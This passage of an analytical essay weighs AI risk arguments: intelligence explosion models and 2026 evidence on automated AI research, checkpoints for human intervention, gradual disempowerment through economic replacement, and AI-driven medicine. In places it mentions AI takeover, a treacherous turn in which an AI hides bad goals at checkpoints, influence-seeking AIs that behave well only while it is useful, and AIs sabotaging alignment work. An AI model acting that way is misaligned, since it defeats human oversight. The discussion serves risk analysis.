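With *r* = 2, the formula predicts infinitely many further doublings within the following week, so the model obviously leaves something out. Software must have some limit, and a thousand researchers working in parallel don't get a thousand times as much done as one. Davidson and Houlden add both effects to the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Three years of progress is a bit less than the distance from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026. That is a big jump, but it might well take a human-level system only part of the way to strongly superhuman.

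The evidence doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For large models, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency gains from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. They report that staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole has tripled every year, *r* is 0.8 with the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, exactly 1 with a threefold gain, and 2.1 with the highest estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, likewise finds that estimates for several branches of AI fall on both sides of 1. One reason is that nobody measures effort well. For instance, counting a field's papers misses the ideas it took from other fields.

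### Why the model needs full automation

In the model, the research workforce doubles when software efficiency doubles only because AI does all of the work. If people still have to do 10% of it, the bottleneck formula caps research at ten times its old speed, however many copies of the AI are running. The threshold for a software explosion is therefore the ability to carry out AI research from start to finish, which an AI could have and still be a poor lawyer. Economically transformative AI might set off a software explosion, but only if none of the tasks it leaves to people are part of AI research.

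Estimates of the present limit differ a lot. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress by speeding up staff would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads this as a 40-fold speed-up of labor and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Under the bottleneck formula, labor accounts for 51% of the process if doubling the pace takes a 40-fold speed-up, and 63% if it takes a fivefold one. A small difference in *f* therefore corresponds to an eightfold difference in *k*. Both estimates rule out an explosion, since even infinitely fast labor would make progress only 2.1 times as fast with a 51% share, or 2.7 times with 63%.

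Much of the remainder is experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips would have ten times as many researchers waiting to use them. But the formula treats the experiments as fixed, while a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and needs fewer of them, so a more capable AI might get past this bottleneck.

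Cunningham and colleagues combine all this in one condition. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three factors is greater than 1: *r*, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. With *r* = 1.5, the product of the other two must exceed two thirds. By their calculation, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The gains engineers report suggest about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, although they find it has been getting stronger.

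### AI doing AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people and that this outcome isn't inevitable. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how close Claude is. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If everything else went at human speed, that share would make the whole process at most 1.35 times as fast. But 26% is a poor estimate of *f*, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and people still spend time supervising the work it does. The rise over six months is more informative, as long as the models didn't start grading more generously.

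Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI with human researchers on judgment, separately from coding. A model or a person proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always runs them on a single chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time for an open-ended problem, such as making a language model resist malicious prompts. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt set the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning that it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

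This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks suited the models because each had a clear score and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. Nobody asked the models to decide which problems were worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward invention.

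Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The share of simulations in which better research judgment alone makes progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the same trend makes the loop self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment and no research spending goes to human researchers. If a third of the spending still goes to them, the loop is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

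The latest independent estimate of the overall speed-up comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the preceding year and a half. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders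 can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Twice the old pace is a large speed-up, but the shortcut requires far more. If going from human-level to strongly superhuman AI would take ten years at the old pace, it would take five at twice that pace. Doing it in six months would require a 20-fold speed-up. The outcome depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

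### Doubts about how far an explosion would go

Thorstad made the most systematic case against rapid self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process speeds up only as much as its slowest necessary step allows, and that chips run into physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in computer chess.

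His point about ideas is weaker than it looks. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of effort, while density doubled roughly 20 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so research can get much harder while *r* stays far above 1. Physical limits are reassuring only if they would stop progress before AI becomes dangerous, and nothing known about chips or software shows that they would stop it before AI is strongly superhuman.

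The point about linear gains is harder to answer. The model measures efficiency, but whether AI could take over depends on its level of ability. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might produce a far more capable system, or a thousand times as many copies of a human-level one. TasteVal hints at Thorstad's pattern, since the models' efficiency accelerated while the quality of their final results stayed on its previous trend.

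An explosion could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve AI software from those useful in the rest of the economy, and the feedback loop needs only the first kind. Those abilities are easy to practice because a computer can check within minutes or hours whether a program runs faster. Nobody can check a political strategy or a new drug that way. So an AI could become far better than any human at tuning algorithms while remaining about as good as a skilled person at negotiating. Even software progress may come in spurts. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary procedures, the other soon takes up nearly all the resources, and progress stalls until AI can improve that one too.

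### Whether there will be checkpoints

One reply to fears about AI is that it won't become superintelligent overnight, and that at each stage along the way people can test the system, restrict it or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI. The argument depends on people recognizing a dangerous stage when they reach it and having time to act before the next one.

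How much time they have depends on *r*. In the table's row for 0.7, the tenth doubling lasts more than two years, which is long enough to pass a law. In the row for 2, the last three doublings together take 12 days. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. They also imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

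Recognizing that a checkpoint has been reached also takes time. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. That delay is tolerable at the present pace, but in the table's row for 2, it's enough time for the first two doublings. And if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, an AI with bad goals would try to look harmless at every checkpoint.

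Still, even a fast explosion has checkpoints before it. The software loop can't take off until AI does all of AI research, and companies have to decide to hand that work over. They can track AI's rising share of the work, as Anthropic does, and keep people in charge of some necessary step. The main worry is that a company that stops there may lose to one that doesn't. So the checkpoints argument is fairly strong until full automation, at least where rivals can be persuaded to wait too. After that, it holds only if *r* is below 1 or something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows progress.

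People who warn of an intelligence explosion usually assume that AI would move from one capability level to the next within weeks or months, while people who trust in checkpoints assume it would take years. The 2026 evidence doesn't rule out either speed.

### What it costs to rely on an explosion

Anyone who uses rapid self-improvement to skip the question of capability levels must also assume four things: AI does all of AI research, *r* stays above 1 for long enough, experiments do not hold the process back, and the gains spread to the abilities that the argument is about. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 24%.

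The classic argument about a single AI relies most heavily on the explosion, because it needs a strongly superhuman system, ideally with no close rival. A three-month lead over competitors is a small advantage if software efficiency doubles every two months, but a large one if it doubles every three days. Karnofsky's argument requires much less, because each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies, even if *r* is below 1 and no copy gets smarter. After an explosion, the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking would apply to a stronger AI, but the explosion itself is not evidence about what that AI wants.

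Optimists can rely on an intelligence explosion too. Someone who expects superintelligence to transform medicine within two years of the first human-level AI is assuming that AI will advance quickly from human level to superintelligence, so they can't answer worries about takeover by saying that there will be plenty of time to notice and fix problems.

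## Gradual loss of human control through economic replacement

People could lose control of their future even if no AI tries to take it. A takeover, whether by one system or a coordinated population, requires AIs that seek power and can win it. Even without such AIs, companies, governments and audiences may keep choosing AI over people because it is cheaper or better, until people have little influence over the economy, government or culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave this process its name.

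Their argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are among them, but institutions also need people. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who turn up for work. People who are needed can refuse, so those in charge have to offer them something. Once AI can do the work, refusing it is no longer a threat. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

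1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today.
2. They do so partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. AI will replace most of that work and thought, because organizations that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't.
4. Systems that no longer need people will serve them less well.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
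6. The loss could therefore become nearly total and permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing all meaningful say over where civilization goes. It counts the loss as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that say.

The argument assumes that institutions serve people fairly well today, which is questionable. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy issues in the United States from 1981 to 2002. The study found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. The essay concludes that weak institutions will let dependence on AI spread faster. But the study suggests that being needed as workers has not given people much influence over policy, and if so,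 they have less influence to lose than the argument assumes.

### How losses spread between the economy, culture and the state

Wages let people decide what companies produce, because companies make what people with money will buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The early rise makes sense if AI speeds up part of a job and makes the part humans still do more valuable. Wages would then collapse when AI can do that part too. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be poor evidence against the argument.

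Culture has so far depended on people to create and spread it. An ideology that made its followers stop working or stop having children would tend to die out with them. If AI did the work and made most of what people read and watched, a society could adopt such an ideology and still produce as much as before. Harm could begin earlier, while people still work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster, they could outcompete people working without AI even if what they produce reflects human values less well.

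Officials and soldiers can refuse a government's orders, and taxpayers can strike or leave. A government with automated offices, automated weapons and revenue from AI companies would have less to fear from them.

Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI. Its profits rise, and it spends some of them lobbying against a law to protect drivers' jobs. The drivers' union has lost its members' dues and can't match the spending. The government now collects more from the company than it did from the drivers, so it has its own reason to side with the company. Meanwhile, the drivers spend more time with AI companions and AI-written news, which may not tell them what is going on. People as a whole could lose power in this way without anyone wanting them to.

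*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this. The spiral in the haulage example could equally well start with money.

Feedback can also work against the loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People form unions, riot, pass laws and vote governments out, sometimes because of what they expect to happen rather than what already has. The objection is strong for the early stages. For later stages, its strength depends on whether people act while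 a strike or a refusal to serve still gives them leverage, because after that they have only votes and whatever goodwill remains.

### Christiano's earlier scenario

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019) and called it "going out with a whimper". He argued that goals are easier to pursue when they are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. AI widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best. A police force might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, and investors might "own" companies while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is doing good.

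In a second part of the scenario, training also produces AIs that seek influence and behave well as long as that is useful to them. Eventually a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. This is much closer to a takeover, although the AIs don't need to have planned one together.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, requires less capable AI than Christiano's argument does. In the first part of his argument, people lose control because their reasoning can no longer compete with manipulation that AI keeps refining, so AI has to be better than people at steering people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI only has to do people's jobs acceptably for less money, since companies can replace workers without manipulating them.

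### A state that no longer depends on wages

Invented figures can show how a government's incentives might change. The government takes 40% of all income, and total income before AI is 100.

| Stage | Wages | Profits and other income | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| AI doubles output, wages hold steady | 60 | 140 | 80 | 30% |
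| Output doubles again, AI replaces most workers | 20 | 380 | 160 | 5% |

From the top row to the bottom, the government becomes more able to look after people but has less financial reason to do so. If half the workers stopped paying tax, it would lose 30% of its revenue in the top row and 2.5% in the bottom one. In the bottom row, it could replace everyone's original wages with less than 40% of its revenue.

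A state's financial reason to educate its citizens can disappear long before people stop working. Suppose schooling a child costs the state 100 and raises the child's lifetime wages by 400. At a tax rate of 40%, the state gets back 160, so even a government that cares only about money will build schools. If AI cuts the wage gain to 250, a fall of 37.5%, the state only breaks even and no longer has a purely financial reason to build them.

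The example treats profits as independent of workers, but in the middle row a general strike might stop most of the AI companies too. It also ignores votes. Retired people pay little tax on wages, but democracies still spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people care about them and expect to grow old. Finally, the example leaves out a government's need for people to enforce its decisions as well as fund them.

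States that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison for governments funded by AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little incentive to look after their citizens, and it proposes taxing AI use before governments funded by AI reach the same position. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on citizens while giving them little political power. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose income. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

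### How much human work has to remain

Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the process has tipping points. The share of work that people still do is probably a poor guide to where they are, because as long as production includes one necessary step that only people can do, those people can stop the rest. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn a tiny share of a country's wages but can ground every flight.

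Only workers who are still needed have that leverage. If 5% of the workforce is indispensable, a government or company has to keep that 5% content and can neglect everyone else. Economic replacement can therefore disempower most people while some human work remains essential, but it can't disempower everyone until AI can do practically all of that work, including the physical part. AI also has to be cheap, because a system that is as good as a skilled nurse but costs three times as much won't replace many nurses.

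The labor market evidence so far comes from technologies well below this level of capability. Many economists expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies did, while many AI researchers expect mass unemployment, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). The two groups often assume different levels of capability. The economists rely on the history of technologies that took over some tasks, while the researchers are predicting what happens when AI can do all or most cognitive work. The history is encouraging, since the median American's income rose by about 50% after inflation between 1974 and 2022, despite decades of automation. But none of those technologies could also do the new jobs that replaced the old ones. The leading models of late 2026 don't seem able to yet either, since they fail to meet the standard for Epoch AI's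 own staff.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

The best-known argument that people will still have jobs is meant to hold even if AI becomes better than people at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). A worker has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less value elsewhere by doing it than others would. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour and has no more valuable work to do. The computing power should therefore go to engineering, and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

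The example shows that she will have work, but her pay depends on the price of computing power. If five hours of her care are as good as one hour of the AI's, no patient will pay her more an hour than a fifth of what the AI's hour costs, or more than the $200 her own hour is worth.

| Price of computing power for one AI hour | Most she can earn per hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
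| $50 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 |

She has a comparative advantage in every row, but if she needs $10 an hour to live, she would starve on the wage in the last one. Better AI has the same effect as cheaper computing power. If the AI were 50 times as good as her instead of five times, she could earn only $1 an hour when computing power costs $50 an hour. In an online discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an optimistic essay on wages, one participant also objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, and nobody there knew of a mathematical answer.

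Smith replies to this kind of objection that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more AI, so computing power will always have valuable uses. But competition pushes the price of computing power toward the cost of making more of it, however rich the buyers are. The price will stay high only if something keeps chips scarce. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, but each new generation of factories makes far more computing power, and the cost of a single calculation has fallen for decades.

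Smith acknowledges that his argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need both. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and labor used to keep them had more profitable uses. Smith concludes that governments may need to restrict how much land and energy data centers use. His reassurance therefore relies on governments protecting people from AI companies, which makes it a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that governments will have less and less reason to do so.

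Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a gloomier conclusion with a standard model of production:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ, where *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, wages fall by 60% if AI makes the supply of labor ten times as large while capital and technology stay the same. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't fall. But land can't grow, and giving it a share of production lowers *a* and *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, tenfold growth in both labor and capital cuts wages by 37%, and technology has to improve by 58% to make up for it.

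Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't expect this to last, because physical limits will eventually slow innovation. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He is explicit that he means AI that can replace people in all labor, including physical work. This is a higher level of capability than human-level AI, which covers only jobs done at a computer. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

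Even good wages wouldn't restore people's leverage. In Smith's example, the AI working as an engineer and the human doctor together produce $2,200 of value. If the doctor goes on strike, only the $200 from her own work is lost, whereas an air traffic controller who strikes today can stop a whole flight.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent the loss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique from 2025, mainly objects that if wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. It argues that AIs that don't own property can't accumulate wealth, and that if they did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Rich humans would still decide which culture sold, and presidents and heads of AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, then act to prevent it. The critique accepts that most people might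 lose influence, but predicts that a few humans would hold the power. Its rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view, that people would lose control even if every AI served its user and developer, and would probably not survive long afterwards. But it assumes that AI progresses to superintelligence, a much higher level of capability than the argument about jobs requires.

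Part of the disagreement is about whom the AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry, including its interest in a bigger budget, without serving the minister or the public. Similarly, Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Critics can answer that British kings gave up their powers after a civil war and a revolution, so people noticed the change.

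Ownership also depends on the state more than it seems to. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing left if the government stops enforcing property rights. An AI can also harm its user by following the user's wishes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter notes that people want contradictory things, such as a good future and not having to think about unpleasant subjects. An assistant that helps its user avoid those subjects is aligned in the ordinary sense, but the user may still end up powerless.

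The outcome for the owners depends largely on what it costs to keep humans in charge. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one spends 10% of its wealth, once, on keeping humans in control. If both then grow at the same rate, that company keeps 47% of their combined wealth forever. Suppose instead that human control slows its growth to 9% a year while the other company grows at 10%. Its share falls to 39% after 50 years and 14% after 200. The critics think the cost is small and paid only once, because a capable, obedient AI can compete just as hard for a human owner. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on a recurring cost, and nobody has shown that the cost would recur when AI is well aligned. A skeptic in the LessWrong discussion listed three assumptions about the world that make total loss of human power look unlikely. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment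 seemed possible even if none of the assumptions failed completely, and expected the one about AI rights to weaken first. The author also found gradual disempowerment interesting partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. The skeptic was not persuaded, and asked for one concrete story in which shareholders, politicians and dictators all lose out to AIs that nobody endorses.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment at over 100 times human speed, and they would either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. The second argument assumes far more capable AI than a company needs to replace its accountants. If disempowerment begins with human-level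 systems, people may have to respond without superintelligent help.

### Where the argument holds

Cheap human-level AI combined with capable robots is enough for most people to lose their bargaining power, even if no system outdoes the best humans, hides its goals or coordinates with others. Without the robots, governments and companies would still need soldiers, nurses and electricians, so office workers would lose leverage long before those workers did. The claim that every human would lose power is much weaker at this level of capability, because owners and officials would still control AIs no smarter than they are.

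With economically transformative AI, people still do some necessary tasks, so the full argument fails. But workers whom AI replaces could already lose influence, and the financial case for investing in them could weaken. People also have the most power to change course at this stage, because a strike or a hostile election still matters.

If AI is moderately superhuman, the argument applies to decision-makers as well as workers. A chief executive who overrules an AI that is better at strategy will tend to lose to one who doesn't, so even top leaders face pressure to hand over decisions. Whether they keep real control then depends on whose interests the AIs serve and whether human oversight remains a competitive disadvantage.

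Strongly superhuman AI would fully satisfy the premise about replacement, since people would contribute almost nothing that it couldn't do better. But people's future would depend mainly on the AI's goals and whom it obeyed. If it obeyed a few owners, they would hold concentrated power. An AI that obeyed nobody could take control directly, without economic competition first wearing down human influence.

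## The claim that AI will cure nearly all diseases

Hopeful arguments about AI also depend on it reaching a certain level of capability, and the best-known example concerns medicine. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He expects this to include preventing and treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

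### The AI that Amodei has in mind

Amodei assumes *powerful AI*, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

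Each copy is moderately superhuman, because it outdoes the best individuals but not everyone together. But a million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, roughly as much as all the world's researchers do. Amodei gives the copies' ability, number and speed separately, which shows that the forecast relies on all three.

The 5 to 10 years begin only when such a system exists. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026, but the leading models of late 2026 don't meet his definition. They can prove unsolved theorems, which the definition requires, but they still do worse than a good employee on Epoch AI's tasks. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the definition and asks people to be equally precise about the level of AI when they discuss its risks. He writes that powerful AI could be one or two years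 away, or considerably further.

Shorter versions of the claim usually leave out the level of capability it assumes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, describes Isomorphic's mission as using AI to "solve all disease", according to Fitt Insider's *Isomorphic Labs Aims to Solve All Disease* (2026). No result could disprove this ambition, because it specifies neither a date nor a level of capability. Commentators leave out the level too. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), a fairly cautious article, repeats Amodei's figures but not his definition of the AI that would achieve them. A reader of that version could easily think the forecast is about the chatbots they already use.

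### Returns to intelligence

Amodei's main question is how much being smarter helps with a particular task, which he calls the *marginal returns to intelligence*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer scientist. He lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Animal experiments can take months and human ones years, and many have to follow one another.
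- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* In a chaotic system, a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- *Human constraints.* These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For instance, AI might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces an animal experiment.

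Amodei's case for a large speed-up rests on major discoveries, which come roughly once a year and which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, often with little money, which suggests that talent matters more than resources. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing.

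CRISPR is weaker evidence for this claim than it seems. Bacteria have thousands of odd features that never led to anything useful, and an AI in the 1980s would have had to recognize without hindsight that CRISPR was different. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR at a chosen gene, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until 2023. Most of those 11 years went into development and trials.

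Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before. If the halves add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast, near the bottom of Amodei's range of 5 times (50 years of progress in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5). But if every treatment needs a discovery followed by an equally long period of development, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Amodei replies in effect that the rest of biology mostly follows from the big discoveries. That is reasonable over a century, but a 10-year forecast requires the treatments themselves to arrive within 10 years.

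His figure for cancer is also more ambitious than his general prediction. He points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

### From target to approved drug

Developing a drug often takes more than ten years and costs over $2 billion, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, an article about the drug company Insilico Medicine. Much of that money pays for drugs that fail. Researchers first choose a *target*, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a small number of people, phase 2 trials provide early evidence of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 trials test it in many more patients. A regulator then reviews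 the evidence.

The table uses round numbers close to the industry's past averages.

| Stage | Years | Share of drugs that pass | Left out of 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 4 | | 100 |
| Phase 1 | 1 | 60% | 60 |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 30% | 18 |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 60% | 11 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 90% | 10 |

An AI that made discovery, the first stage, four times as fast would shorten the process from 11 years to 8. A far stronger AI that made discovery instant would save just one more year, bringing the total to 7 years and making the process only about 1.6 times as fast as it was originally.

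AI could do much more good by choosing better drugs. If 30% of the drugs that enter trials succeeded instead of 10%, 100 candidates would produce 30 approvals instead of 10, even if trials took just as long. People who are already ill mainly care how long a new drug takes to reach them, but the number of diseases that doctors can treat in 2045 depends more on how many drugs succeed.

Tripling the success rate would be hard. The lowest pass rate is in phase 2, where many drugs that worked in animals turn out not to help patients. One way to reach 30% is to raise the pass rates of the three phases to 80%, 60% and 70%. Of every 100 drugs tested, 48 would then reach phase 3 instead of 18. Phase 3 trials are the largest, and companies would need the patients, doctors and money to run 2.7 times as many of them.

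Amodei argues that better drugs would shorten trials too, because much of the delay comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the size of a simple trial that compares a drug with a placebo:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients.

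The formula doesn't include how long patients have to wait for a result. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against covid, which regulators approved within nine months. Infections were so common that the trials collected enough cases quickly. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to wait until enough people on the placebo became ill, which could take years however well the drug worked.

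Amodei thinks a very good drug could get through trials and review in about one year. If he is right, a drug that AI discovers in the ninth year after powerful AI arrives could still reach patients within the ten years his forecast covers. But if trials and review keep taking seven years, any drug discovered after the third year will miss that deadline. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on how long trials take as on how intelligent the AI is.

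### Rentosertib and other drugs from AI

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the clearest test so far, because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that no existing drug reverses. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing took about 18 months. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that this usually takes the industry three to five years.

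The later stages moved at a more ordinary pace. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, the company began a phase 2a trial in China in June 2023. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, enrolling 71 patients at 22 sites took nine months and the last patient finished in August 2024, so testing a 12-week treatment took 14 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3. The gap between the phase 2a and phase 3 trials was longer than the whole search for the molecule.

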